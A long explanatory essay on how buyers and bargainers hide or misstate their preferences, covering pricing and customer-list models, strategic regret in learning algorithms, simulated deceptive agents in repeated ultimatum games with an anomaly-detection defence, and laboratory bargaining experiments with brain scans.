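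Strategic customers who value both products at 10 have a reason to refuse the first offer. They can't all refuse, because then only people who didn't much want the second product would buy the first, and a strategic customer who bought it would be offered a low price for the second. In equilibrium, about 18 of the 41 would refuse a price of 10. The second shop would then face about 68 people who hadn't bought the first product, and about 27 of them would pay 10. It would earn about 273 from these 68 whether it charged 10 or 4, so it wouldn't pay anything for the list. The first shop would sell to only 32 people at 10, so it charges 4 instead.

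| | First shop's price | Revenue from sales | Revenue from list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list for sale | 10 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| List for sale, naive customers | 10 | 500 | 110 | 610 |
| List for sale, strategic customers | 4 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

The second shop isn't fooled in the last case. Everyone buys the first product at 4, so a list of buyers contains no information about who would pay 10 for the second. The first shop loses 100 because it can sell the list, even though the list is worthless, while customers gain 300 from its lower price.

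Customers don't always gain from strategic refusal. If the lower value is 3 instead of 4, about 9 people refuse, but the first shop still does best by charging 10. It loses about 86 in sales, and customers gain nothing. Taylor shows that both outcomes are possible, so it is hard to say in general whether refusing helps customers.

### Learning from a patient buyer

The sellers in these models know how common each kind of buyer is. A seller who doesn't know this has to learn it from buyers' choices, which gives buyers another reason to mislead the seller. Amin and colleagues show that a standard measure of how well an algorithm learns can fail to reflect this problem at all.

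The measure is regret, the difference between what the algorithm earned and what it would have earned by charging the best fixed price throughout. Suppose an advertising slot is worth 0.9 to a buyer, but she refuses every price above 0.1. A good learning algorithm will soon charge her about 0.1. Its regret is close to zero, because 0.1 is the best fixed price against a buyer who refuses anything higher. Amin and colleagues instead use "strategic regret", which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. By that measure, the seller's regret is about 0.8 per round.

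One of their algorithms starts with a price of 1 and lowers it after each refusal. With their recommended setting for a million rounds, each cut is only about 0.1%, so a buyer gains very little from one refusal. The seller's loss depends on the buyer's horizon (the sum of her discount factors). If the slot is worth 0.5 to her and each round matters 90% as much as the one before, her horizon is 10 rounds, and their bound limits the seller's loss to about 4% of what a truthful buyer would have paid. If each round matters 99.9% as much, her horizon is about 1,000 rounds, and the bound exceeds the seller's entire possible revenue and so guarantees nothing.

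No algorithm can remove the problem completely. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least one-twelfth of her horizon. If she doesn't discount the future, the regret is more than 83,000 over a million rounds with prices of at most 1.

The proof treats the algorithm as a menu. Each way of responding to the prices gets the buyer a certain number of slots at a certain average price, and she can choose any of them. A buyer who values a slot at 0.9 can behave as though she valued it at 0.3. The seller is therefore no better off than if he offered the menu once, without knowing anything about her. He could learn what slots are worth to her by choosing his prices at random, because she would then have no reason to lie. But using what he learned would give her a reason to lie.

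Bidders can also be the ones who learn, while the auctioneer tries to exploit them. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for bidding algorithms that have low regret and resist this exploitation.

### Where deception survives

Buyers in these equilibria hide what they want, but sellers correctly expect them to. For anyone to be systematically fooled, some people have to reason less well than the theory usually assumes. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allies' feint at Calais and attack on Normandy in June 1944. Players in its model lie about their intentions, whereas the fruit buyer hides a preference, but the role of naive players is similar.

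The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* give payoffs for this example. These are the Allies' payoffs, and the Germans' are the same with the sign reversed:

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

If both sides are fully rational, the Germans ignore anything the Allies say about their plans. They defend Calais 60% of the time, and the Allies earn 0.2 on average.

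Now suppose that a share $g$ of German commanders believe what they hear. The Allies say that they will attack Normandy and then attack Calais. Credulous commanders defend Normandy, which earns the Allies 2, and rational ones see through the lie and defend Calais, which costs the Allies 1. The average is $3g - 1$, which is more than 0.2 when more than 40% of commanders are credulous. If fewer are, the rational commanders can defend Calais often enough to bring the overall share back to 60%, and the lie gains the Allies nothing. (The real feint was the other way round, which this simplified calculation doesn't explain.)

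In some of the main cases that Crawford considers, rational players exploit the less rational ones without being fooled themselves. The level 1 buyer exploits the level 0 seller in a similar way, but is certain that the seller is at level 0. Crawford's rational players know that the other side may be either naive or rational, and they take both possibilities into account.

*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) models a subtler mistake. Some players know how others behave on average across a group of situations, but not how they behave in each one. Suppose that house buyers typically make ten claims to a seller. Nine are about small things such as parking and are always true, while the tenth is about their budget and is always false. A seller who knows only that 90% of buyers' claims are true will think each claim is 90% likely to be true. Selling more houses will keep confirming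 that average, but he will misjudge the claim about the budget every time. He can make this mistake without underestimating how deeply buyers reason, because it comes from putting claims about parking and budgets in the same category.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) model a population in which people's preferences evolve along with their ability to deceive. Greater sophistication is costly, but it lets people deceive less sophisticated opponents in some encounters. In the rest, each person can see what the other wants. They find that essentially only efficient outcomes, which waste none of what the two people could gain together, can be stable. Under some further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain one person could get by departing from it alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

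This suggests that how common manipulation becomes depends partly on how demanding it is to be good at it. But Heller and Mohlin assume that greater sophistication makes deception possible, so their result can't show that it does.

### Promising not to use the answer

When customers are strategic, the first shop in Taylor's example earns 400 if it can sell its customer list and 500 if it can't, so it would like to promise never to sell the list. The fruit seller is in a similar position when he faces a level 3 buyer, since he earns no more than he would by ignoring her walk.

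This kind of promise is hard to make credible. The online toy shop Toysmart told customers that it would never share their information. When it went bankrupt in June 2000, its creditors considered the customer list one of its most valuable assets, and Taylor reports that only a legal challenge by the US Federal Trade Commission stopped the list from being sold. A single company's promise not to use its own records may be even harder to make credible, because outsiders can't easily check.

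Prices are easier to check, and Acquisti and Varian suggest that a seller can commit to charging everyone the same by posting his prices publicly, as supermarkets do. Doing so means giving up the chance to charge keen customers more, including naive ones who would have paid, so a seller with enough naive customers may not want to commit.

### Making honesty the best answer

A seller who wants to know what something is worth to a buyer can also change what happens after the buyer answers. A procedure is incentive compatible if telling the truth is in each person's interest. In the procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964, a buyer states the most she would pay for something. Someone then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys at that price, and otherwise she doesn't buy.

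Suppose that an apple is worth 7 to her and the price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If she says $b$, her expected gain is

$$\frac{1}{10}\int_0^b (7 - p)\,dp = \frac{7b - b^2/2}{10}$$

Her expected gain is 2.45 if she says 7, and 2.25 if she says 5 or 9. If she says 5, she misses out when the price is between 5 and 7, and if she says 9, she sometimes pays more than the apple is worth to her. Her figure affects whether she buys but not what she pays. She doesn't need to know what the seller believes or how the price is drawn, so theory of mind gives her no advantage.

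The seller gives up revenue to get this honesty. If buyers' values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, he earns about 1.67 per buyer on average, but he could earn 2.5 by charging everyone 5.

Answering honestly is also best for the buyer only if nobody uses her answer against her later. Suppose the seller will charge tomorrow whatever figure the buyer states today. If she says 5 instead of 7, she loses 0.2 on average today but saves 2 tomorrow.

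The same problem affects second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In a single auction, each bidder does best to bid what the item is worth to her, whatever the others do. But sellers often set a reserve price, below which they won't sell, and may base it on earlier bids. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys how strategic bidders can manipulate repeated auctions, including by influencing the reserve price. The reserve price matters a lot in online advertising because, as Amin and colleagues point out, many of these auctions have only one bidder, who pays the reserve price if she wins.

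### What the theorems promise

According to the revelation principle, if people reach an outcome in an equilibrium of any set of rules, however much they hide or mislead, then another set of rules can produce the same outcome with truthful reporting as an equilibrium.

In the fruit shop, for example, with noise-free choices and the apple 3 steps away, there is an equilibrium in which buyers take the apple if it is worth more than 1 to them. If the seller weren't watching, they would take it only if it were worth more than 3. Now suppose that each buyer tells a machine what apples are worth to her. The machine chooses the fruit that she would have chosen in equilibrium and shows the seller only that choice. A buyer who values apples at 2 can safely tell the machine the truth, because it will choose the apple, just as she would have done to mislead the seller.

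The machine gets honest answers, but the seller learns no more than before and earns no more. The revelation principle therefore doesn't guarantee that eliciting the truth will benefit the person who wants it. It also doesn't rule out other equilibria in which people lie. And it depends on commitment, because the buyer would have a reason to lie if the machine passed her answer on to the seller. The planner who can't commit to next year's quota has the same problem, so he can't simply ask factories how productive they are.

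The revelation principle only makes truth-telling an equilibrium, so honesty may be a person's best choice only if the others are honest too. A stronger aim is for each person to have an action that is best whatever the others do, as in a single second-price auction. Gibbard's 1973 theorem limits when this is possible. It applies to procedures that don't use chance, can lead to at least three different outcomes and let people rank those outcomes in any order. If everyone always has such a best action under one of these procedures, one person must be a dictator, who can always get whichever of the possible outcomes she likes most.

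Auctions avoid this because they don't have to handle every possible ranking, since auction theory assumes that every bidder would rather pay less and that nobody cares what the others pay. The theorem also doesn't show that manipulation will be common or easy.

Voting is the standard example. Nine people choose between three plans, and the plan with the most votes wins. Four prefer A, three prefer B, and two prefer C but would rather have B than A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins. If the two who prefer C vote for B instead, B wins by five votes to four. Whether they should do this depends on how they expect the other seven to vote.

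## Simulations of repeated bargaining: exploitation, misplaced suspicion and defence

The fruit buyer has only one walk to mislead the seller, but most real bargaining goes on for longer. A victim who keeps getting poor deals might eventually notice that something is wrong, even without understanding the trick. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024) examines this with simulated agents that bargain 12 times in a row. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues use nearly the same game to test a defence.

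### Twelve rounds of the ultimatum game

In each round, the proposer offers the responder a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

Each agent has a threshold, which is the smallest share it considers worth having. Proposers have a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, and in the 2024 simulations responders have a threshold of 0 or 0.35. A proposer with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from a round in which it gives away half. Neither side can see the other's threshold, so each has reason to work out the other's and hide its own.

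The simplest proposers are at level −1. A threshold proposer starts by offering nothing, offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance, and never goes beyond its limit. A random proposer picks each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability and ignores the response.

A level 0 responder allows for both threshold and random proposers. It refuses a threshold proposer's offers until they stop rising, which takes about six rounds. It accepts any offer above its own threshold from a random proposer, because refusing wouldn't change the next offer. Each policy suits its own kind of proposer, but mistaking one kind for the other lowers the responder's earnings. Over 12 rounds against a proposer with a threshold of 0.5, a responder that refuses six offers and then accepts six even splits earns 3 units, while one that accepts 0.1 in every round earns 1.2.

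### Passing for a random proposer

A level 1 proposer can predict all of this. It aims to have the responder accept low offers without resisting, which happens only when the responder believes the proposer is random. To appear random, the level 1 proposer opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4.

An opening offer of 0.1 or more is very strong evidence that the proposer is random, because choices in the 2024 simulations contain little noise (the softmax temperature is 0.01). A threshold proposer would open with 0.1 only about once in 22,000 games, and with anything higher even less often. A random proposer opens with 0.1 one time in 11. The responder initially considers a random proposer and the two kinds of threshold proposer equally likely, but after an opening offer of 0.1, it is 99.9% sure that the proposer is random.

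The responder therefore stops bargaining, and the proposer drops to the lowest offer that the responder will accept and stays there. A random proposer is exactly as likely to make ten offers of 0.1 in a row as any other series of ten, so the repetition by itself isn't evidence against randomness, although a person would start to doubt that the offers were random. The responder uses Bayes' rule to find which explanation on its list fits best, but even that one may fit badly.

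In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues report that a level 1 proposer with a threshold of 0.1 keeps 40% more than the responder expects, and one with a threshold of 0.5 keeps 70% more. A responder that believes offers are random expects an even split on average, so these figures would mean that the proposers keep about 70% and 85% of the money, respectively.

The extra rounds mostly help the proposer, which makes one generous offer and then benefits for the rest of the game, just as the fruit buyer's bluff lowers the price of several purchases. They don't protect the responder, because its beliefs about the proposer are settled after the first round.

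The exploitation also wastes less than honest bargaining. When a level 0 responder haggles with a threshold proposer, refusals lose them about half of the 12 units. When a level 1 proposer deceives the responder, the two share nearly all of the money, although the responder gets much less. In the fruit shop, bluffing reduced the total because buyers ate fruit they didn't like. So manipulation can raise or lower the total, depending on how much would have been lost without it.

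### A responder that expects the trick

A level 2 responder takes into account that a proposer may only be pretending to be random. It can also deceive the proposer. If its threshold is 0, it refuses low offers as though its threshold were 0.35. The level 1 proposer assumes that it faces a level 0 responder, so it takes the refusals as genuine and raises its offer. This works mainly on proposers with a threshold of 0.5, because those with a threshold of 0.1 were already offering enough for it to make little difference.

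*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing* concludes that the ratio of rewards always favours the agent with the deeper model. This overstates how well the level 2 responder does. The proposer never has to offer more than 0.4, so it still keeps more than half of whatever they share. The responder narrows the gap, but has to turn down some money to do so.

### Suspicion of the wrong proposer

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing* introduces over-mentalising with the example of a man whose friend walks past without waving. She may not have seen him, she may have seen him and decided to ignore him, or she may have followed him to that street to upset him by ignoring him. Each successive explanation requires her to have thought more about him, and the first is usually right.

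The level 2 responder has the same problem when the proposer really is random. It would also expect random offers from a schemer, so it takes about 5 rounds to recognise a random proposer, while a level 0 responder takes about 2.

The level 2 responder does worse against a simple threshold proposer. It considers three candidates, a random proposer and level 1 proposers with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. A threshold proposer at level −1 opens with an offer of zero. A level 1 proposer wouldn't do that, because it would reveal what kind of proposer it is. A random proposer offers zero one time in 11, so the responder concludes that the proposer is random.

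The responder then accepts most offers, as it should if they were random. But a threshold proposer raises its offer only after a refusal, and because the responder never refuses, the offers stay low. A few refusals in a row would have made the offers rise steadily, which is unlikely with a random proposer. The responder doesn't try this because it believes the offers are random, in which case refusing would only lose it money.

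This mistake is harder to correct than the level 0 seller's in the fruit shop. The seller sees what the buyer does but misinterprets it, whereas the level 2 responder's own policy prevents the relevant evidence from appearing. Even if the responder saw the offers rise, it couldn't recognise a simple bargainer, because strict nesting leaves that type off its list of possible opponents. It would probably conclude that it was dealing with a schemer, which would also be wrong but more profitable, because it refuses low offers from schemers.

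### What noise changes

These results assume that agents nearly always choose what they think is best. The 2024 simulations also include a version with a softmax temperature of 1 instead of 0.01. A threshold proposer then opens with an offer of zero only about 14% of the time and gives away everything about 5% of the time, so its offers look much like a random proposer's. A level 0 responder can barely tell the different kinds of proposer apart. It still tends to mistake a level 1 proposer for a random one, but with less confidence.

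The level 2 responder now makes a different mistake. It takes a truly random proposer for an erratic level 1 proposer with a low threshold, and no longer thinks that the randomness is a disguise. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing* infers from this that a responder suspects a plot only if it believes the unpredictable behaviour is intentional, which requires a deep enough model of others.

### The link to paranoia

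*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing* proposes that people with paranoia may apply too much theory of mind, reading strategy into behaviour that has none. Psychologists have often looked for a deficit instead. The paper suggests testing this by having people play at least 12 rounds against computer partners with different levels of theory of mind. If the hypothesis is right, people with high paranoia should reason too deeply about simple partners and be slow to adjust, but do as well as anyone else against a partner that really is deceptive.

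The simulations contain no data from people, and they fit the hypothesis only loosely. The responder loses most clearly when it believes that a simple proposer is random and can't be influenced. It then accepts bad offers, which looks more like helplessness (a word the paper itself uses) than suspicion. The responder's three-round delay in trusting a random proposer looks more like suspicion, but it would take further assumptions to get from that delay to a lasting belief that other people intend harm.

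### Refusing to deal with the unexplained

The level 0 responder can be exploited because it settles on the kind of proposer that best explains the offers, even when none explains them well. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues add a test of whether any kind fits. After each round, the responder simulates how each kind of proposer it can model might have behaved so far, and compares these simulations with the offers it has seen and the total it has earned. To compare the offers, it uses an ordinary file-compression program, because a repetitive series compresses unusually well. If a kind of proposer fails either comparison, the responder rules it out for the rest of the game.

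Once it has ruled out every kind, it concludes that it is facing somebody it can't model, and refuses all further offers.

A responder that accepts every offer from a random proposer will earn 6 units on average over 12 rounds, and more than 90% of the time it will earn between 4 and 8. A responder that got 0.4 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other eleven would have only 1.5. It can recognise that this is very unlikely to be chance without understanding what the proposer is doing.

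When the responder refuses every offer, both players lose money, but the proposer loses much more. With ten rounds left and offers of 0.1, the responder gives up 1 unit and the proposer loses 9. A level 1 proposer can simulate the responder, including the point at which it will stop cooperating, so it has a reason to make better offers before then. The threat is credible because the responder carries it out automatically, without considering that 0.1 is better than nothing.

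The threat works because of the proposer's deeper model of the responder, which also made the exploitation possible. An opponent that knows about the checks will adapt to them, so the defence limits exploitation but does not end it.

### What the defence costs

With one choice of settings, the defence reduced the ratio of the proposer's earnings to the responder's by more than 40%. This ratio can also fall when both sides earn less, so the responder's reward is more informative. Alon and colleagues tried five settings for each of the two checks. The results below are averages per round.

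| Proposer | Responder without the defence | Responder with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About 0.5 | About 0.4 with loose checks, and much less with strict ones |
| Level 1, threshold 0.1 | 0.1 | Up to about 0.2, but less than 0.1 with some settings |
| Level 1, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | More than 0.1 only if both checks are at their loosest |

The proposer with a threshold of 0.5 is a hard case because it can't behave much better and still gain. To pass convincingly as a random proposer, it would have to give away half on average, which would leave it with no gain. Unless the checks are loose, it soon triggers them, and both sides get nothing from then on. The proposer loses a lot, but the responder would have been better off accepting 0.1.

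The false alarms against random proposers follow from how the checks work. The paper is inconsistent about which way the setting for the reward check runs, but in the printed algorithm a value of 0.1 means the total must fall within the middle 80% of the simulated totals, and a value of 0.3 narrows this to the middle 40%. At 0.1, an honest random proposer has about a one in five chance of failing in any given round. The responder repeats the check after every round and treats any failure as permanent, so the risk builds up over the game. In the simulations, the false-alarm rate is a little under one half with the loosest settings and close to 100% with the strictest. Alon and colleagues describe the mechanism as overly aggressive.

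The defence raises the responder's payoff by at most about 0.1 per round against a deceiver with a low threshold, and lowers it by at least 0.1 per round against an honest random proposer. On these figures, the responder avoids a net loss from the defence only if it meets at least as many of these deceivers as honest random proposers.

As described, the reward check also reacts to totals that are too high, so an unexpectedly generous proposer could lose the responder's cooperation. Alon and colleagues point out that the check could easily be changed to ignore high totals, but that generosity is sometimes the first stage of a trick. They also suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a degree of confidence, so that one odd offer wouldn't end the game.

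They mention that an oversensitive check could also explain paranoia, without requiring deep reasoning about other people. The two explanations predict different behaviour in this game. A level 2 responder that over-mentalises accepts poor offers from a simple proposer, whereas a level 0 responder with an oversensitive check refuses everything.

### A game in which the safe response is cheap

The defence does better in a second game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. One of two payoff tables applies throughout, and only the row player can know which. These are the row player's payoffs in the first table:

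| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |

In the second table, the left and middle columns change places and the right column's signs are reversed.

When the first table applies, a level −1 row player prefers the top row, which has the higher average payoff. A level 0 column player infers from this choice that the first table applies, so it picks the middle column and loses nothing. A level 1 row player starts with the bottom row instead. The column player then wrongly infers that the second table applies and picks the left column, expecting to lose nothing, but loses 4.

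A level 2 column player recognises this and picks the right column, so the row player loses 2 each round. The row player can't imagine an opponent that does this on purpose, so it attributes the choice to noise and carries on. Alon and colleagues then gave the row player the same kind of alarm. When the alarm goes off, the row player switches to the top row, which has the better worst case. The column player's best response is the middle column, which gives both players zero.

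Here the row player's safe response is the same as honest play, so the row player loses very little by using it. In the ultimatum game, however, responding to an alarm destroys money the two sides could have shared. Such a defence is therefore harder to design for mixed-motive games, because the victim still needs something from the agent it distrusts.

### When deeper modelling helps the other side

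In the ultimatum game, the amount of money is fixed, and an agent that reveals its threshold only weakens its position. In other negotiations, the two sides may find a deal that is better for both.

de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, simulate a board game called Colored Trails. Each player has four coloured chips and spends them to cross tiles of the same colour on the way to a goal. Two rival traders each offer to swap chips with a third player, who takes the better offer or neither. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, and each unused chip is worth 5.

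They count depth of reasoning in "orders". An order 0 trader attributes no beliefs or goals to anyone and learns from experience which offers succeed, so it is closest to level −1 here. An order 1 trader is closest to level 0, and so on. The match is rough because their agents also adjust to how deeply the others seem to reason.

When the same game repeats with the same board, chips and goals, trading raises the players' scores by these amounts on average:

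| Both traders | Each trader gains | Third player gains | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 51.4 |
| Order 2 | 14.4 | 28.1 | 56.9 |

The third player benefits most from the traders' deeper reasoning, although she doesn't use theory of mind herself. An order 2 trader makes her a better offer because it expects its rival to think about what she wants, but only if it thinks the rival is capable of such reasoning. Order 3 helps only the trader that uses it, and order 4 adds no significant benefit.

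This doesn't contradict the results of Alon and colleagues, because the games differ in two ways. The third player can choose between two offers, whereas the ultimatum responder can only accept or reject one proposer's offer. Players in this game can also see each other's chips and goals, so nobody has a preference to hide. Reasoning more deeply to predict a rival's next offer is a different skill from doing so to mislead others about one's preferences.

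In an earlier version of the game, only two players take turns making offers, and neither knows the other's goal. If one needs black chips and the other needs white ones, both gain from finding this out, and each offer reveals something about what the player making it needs. *Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) reports that order 1 helps only a little in this game but order 2 helps a great deal, because agents can then think about how to communicate their interests. Similarly, the buyer walks to the distant orange so that the helper will understand her.

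In their 2022 paper, de Weerd and colleagues write that higher orders of theory of mind did not lead to higher scores in the two-player game. They suggest that repeated offers on one board gave simpler agents enough chances to learn. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 result, so that result is weak evidence that deeper modelling makes honest communication more profitable.

### Arms races

An exploited agent could also respond by learning to reason more deeply. Alon and colleagues warn, citing 2023 work by their co-author Stefan Sarkadi, that this could turn into a cognitively demanding arms race. They prefer their alarm partly because it needs less computation. An opponent that reasons more deeply than the agent could also manipulate the learning process.

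The scores in Colored Trails resemble a small arms race. A trader whose rival is at order 0 can raise its average score from about 15 to 16.8 by moving from order 0 to order 1. But when both traders are at order 2, each scores slightly less than when both were at order 0, and the third player benefits. The simulations don't deduct points for the effort of reasoning. If they did, the traders at order 2 would be even further below their order 0 scores.

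Deeper reasoners don't always take over a population, either. De Weerd and colleagues (2015) describe work by Devaine and colleagues in which agents with more successful strategies become more common over time. In a competitive game of hide-and-seek, only the deepest reasoners survived. In a game where players gain by coordinating, the population settled at two-thirds order-2 agents and one-third order-1 agents. De Weerd and colleagues also cite a study by Franke and Galeazzi, in which the simplest agents could sometimes invade a population made up entirely of deep reasoners. Both studies suggest that the value of depth depends on the other agents in the population, which a simulation of two agents with fixed levels can't show.

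### What the designers decide in advance

A simulation can show that a mechanism works and which steps it depends on. It is less useful for measuring how much theory of mind helps an agent, because the result depends on which agent the designers choose for comparison.

The fruit shop example raised the question of whether a buyer could learn from a hundred visits what she could infer on the first by using theory of mind. Simulations of the Colored Trails game give a rough answer. After 1,000 games on an unchanging board against an order 0 rival, an order 1 trader gains only about 2 points more than an order 0 trader does. When the board, chips and goals all change every game, the order 1 trader gains 22.0 points and the order 0 trader gains nothing. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that theory of mind is most useful where experience is a poor guide.

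But the second figure probably overstates the advantage. There are $5^{25}$ possible boards, or about 300 million billion, and an order 0 trader learns about each one separately. After 1,000 games it still asks for all of the third player's chips for nothing. A trader with no theory of mind could avoid that if it could carry over even a simple lesson from one board to the next, such as that people refuse to give away everything. The comparison therefore shows what theory of mind adds to a learner that can't generalise.

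The ultimatum simulations have a similar limitation. The level 1 proposer can pose as a random one only because the designers put random proposers on the responder's list. Alon and colleagues reply that another disguise would work, as long as the responder treats some other kind of proposer in a way that benefits the deceiver. This is plausible, since the fruit buyer misleads the seller without any random buyers to imitate. But the gain of 40 to 70% is specific to this list, these thresholds and this amount of noise. The proposer also knows the list, the responder's initial beliefs and how noisy its choices are, so it can predict the responder's reaction to any series of offers almost perfectly. The 2024 paper averages over 20 runs for each pairing, which rules out lucky draws but doesn't vary any of these design choices.

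The agents also care only about their own money. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing* leaves out any dislike of unequal splits to isolate the effect of reasoning depth. A responder who resented getting a tenth of the money might refuse such an offer from any proposer, random or not. It would then be much harder to exploit, even if it reasoned no more deeply about the proposer.

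## Evidence from people: laboratory games and real markets

Unlike the simulated agents, people have to guess how others reason, and many dislike lying. They also bring habits from earlier bargains. So when people misstate what they want in an experiment, they may be predicting what the other side will believe or repeating what has worked for them before.

### Buyers who suggest a price

*Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game* (Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues, 2010) describes the laboratory game closest to the fruit shop. A buyer and a seller play 60 rounds. In each round, the buyer learns from a computer what an imaginary object is worth to her, from 1 to 10. She suggests a price, and the seller, who doesn't know the value, sets the actual price. If the actual price is below her value, the trade goes through and she keeps the difference. Otherwise both get nothing.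 Neither player finds out whether a trade went through, and the experimenters pay out the total at the end.

The buyer's suggestion is cheap talk. She wants the lowest possible price whatever the object is worth, so in a single round a rational seller would have no reason to believe her.

Over 60 rounds, many sellers formed a view of how credible their buyer was. According to National Geographic's *The signature of the bluffing brain*, buyers had settled into three styles by the second half of the game. "Incrementalists" suggested about half of the object's value. "Conservatives" mostly suggested low prices and took little notice of the value. "Strategists" suggested high prices for low-value objects and low prices for high-value ones. One strategist explained, "I tried to throw off [the] seller by saying the low things were high."

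In *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the data and explained why this can work. A seller who gets the same low suggestion every time can tell that it is unrelated to the value, but if the suggestions vary, he may think they follow it. Incrementalists and strategists send the same mixture of high and low suggestions, so the seller can't tell the two types apart without knowing the values.

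A calculation with a hypothetical seller shows how the buyer's strategy affects earnings. Suppose all ten values are equally likely and the seller charges whatever the buyer suggests, as long as her suggestions vary. If they don't vary, he ignores them and charges 5, his best price when he has no information about her value. The incrementalist suggests half the value, rounded up, and the strategist makes the same suggestions in reverse order. Average earnings per round are as follows.

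| Buyer | Price when the value is 10 | Price when the value is 2 | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incrementalist | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Strategist | 1 | 5 (no trade) | 3.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Conservative | 5 | 5 (no trade) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The strategist gives up trades on cheap objects, which could not have earned her much, and in return looks honest when the object is valuable. As in the fruit shop, the deception costs the victim more than the deceiver gains.

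The strategist's suggestions carry as much information about the value as the incrementalist's. A seller who knew either buyer's code could earn 4.1 per round and leave her with 1.3, which is less than the conservative gets. Both buyers therefore rely on the seller not to work out their code and exploit it. If he can't tell which of the two he faces, he earns more by ignoring the suggestions when more than about 24% of such buyers are strategists.

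### What the three styles reveal about reasoning

These styles don't reliably show a person's level of theory of mind. A conservative may have concluded that a sensible seller would ignore her, or she may not have thought about it much. An incrementalist may understand the trick as well as a strategist does but prefer to share the money, because people's choices in this game depend on what they consider fair as well as on how deeply they reason. Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all their buyers the same reward function, which an experimenter can't do with people.

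The number of styles also comes partly from the method. Luo and colleagues measured how steeply each buyer's suggestions rose with the values and how closely those suggestions fitted a straight line, then had an algorithm sort the buyers into three groups on these two measures. The algorithm would have returned three groups even if buyers varied smoothly from one extreme to the other.

The case for theory of mind is stronger for the strategists because buyers never learned whether a trade had gone through, so they couldn't have discovered by trial and error that reversed suggestions pay. They had to think of the tactic during the experiment or already know it from elsewhere. The strategist's remark about throwing off the seller also describes an intention to change his beliefs, although people's explanations of their own choices aren't always reliable.

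General intelligence doesn't seem to explain why some people are strategists. National Geographic reports that the three groups didn't differ in IQ or social background. Luo and colleagues report that buyers' earnings weren't significantly correlated with IQ, age, gender or socioeconomic status.

*Distinct contributions of the amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus to suspicion* (2012) uses a cognitive hierarchy model to study how players judge the information they receive in a repeated bargaining game. Sellers in this game weren't simply trusting or suspicious. How much weight people give a message depends on how suspicious the situation makes them to begin with and on how much suspicion the other person's behaviour adds. The strictly nested sellers in the fruit shop don't mix trust and suspicion in this way.

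### Brain scans and the intention to deceive

Both players were in brain scanners during the game. In strategists, activity in the right temporoparietal junction rose with their expected payoff. Bhatt and colleagues found no such correlation in the other groups. Psychologists associate this region with thinking about other people's beliefs, so the result fits the idea that strategists consider the seller's beliefs most carefully when a lot of money is at stake. But the region is also involved in switching attention between goals, and strategists have more goals to switch between.

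At the time, Read Montague, who led the study, told National Geographic that it should be possible to identify strategists from scans but that it was "very early days". Seven years later, Luo and colleagues reported 80% accuracy, using estimates of how strongly activity in one brain region predicts later activity in another. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how common strategists are. If one buyer in five is a strategist, a test that labels no one a strategist is also right 80% of the time. Even a test that works shows only that strategists' brain activity is different, and the difference might or might not come from modelling the seller.

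In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015) took the more direct approach of asking people what they expected the other player to do. A sender sees what each of two options would pay her and another player. She tells him that one of them would pay him more, and he chooses between them. He never learns what the other option would have paid, so he can't check whether she told the truth. After sending each message, she states which option she expects him to choose.

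Suppose a woman recommends one of two options, blue or red, to a man, who then chooses for both of them. Blue would pay her more, and red would pay him more. If she thinks he will believe her, she can falsely recommend blue. If she thinks he will assume she is lying, she can truthfully recommend red, and he will choose blue. Volz and colleagues call the true recommendation "sophisticated deception", although a measure of honesty based only on her words would count it as honest.

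They scanned 34 senders, each of whom played 90 of these games. The right temporoparietal junction was more active when senders lied or used sophisticated deception than when they plainly told the truth. They conclude that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive whether or not the message is true.

That conclusion depends on counting any true message as deceptive if the sender expected the receiver not to follow it. But somebody might tell the truth out of principle and still expect disbelief. In 18 of the 90 games, the same option was better for both players, so a sender who told the truth and expected to be ignored had nothing to gain from the receiver's disbelief. Her expectation shows that she was thinking about his beliefs, but not that she wanted to mislead him.

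Senders didn't earn noticeably more than receivers, despite their private information. They received an average of €8.53 on top of their fee, and receivers got €8.26. These averages are noisy because the experimenters paid out only one game per pair, and they are compatible with an advantage of about €3 for either side.

### Seeming fair while taking more

People can also mislead others about what they want while appearing generous. *The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) analyses this in a negotiation over several items. Suppose a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. Each piece of fruit is worth $5 to him. She wants only the apples, which are worth $10 each to her.

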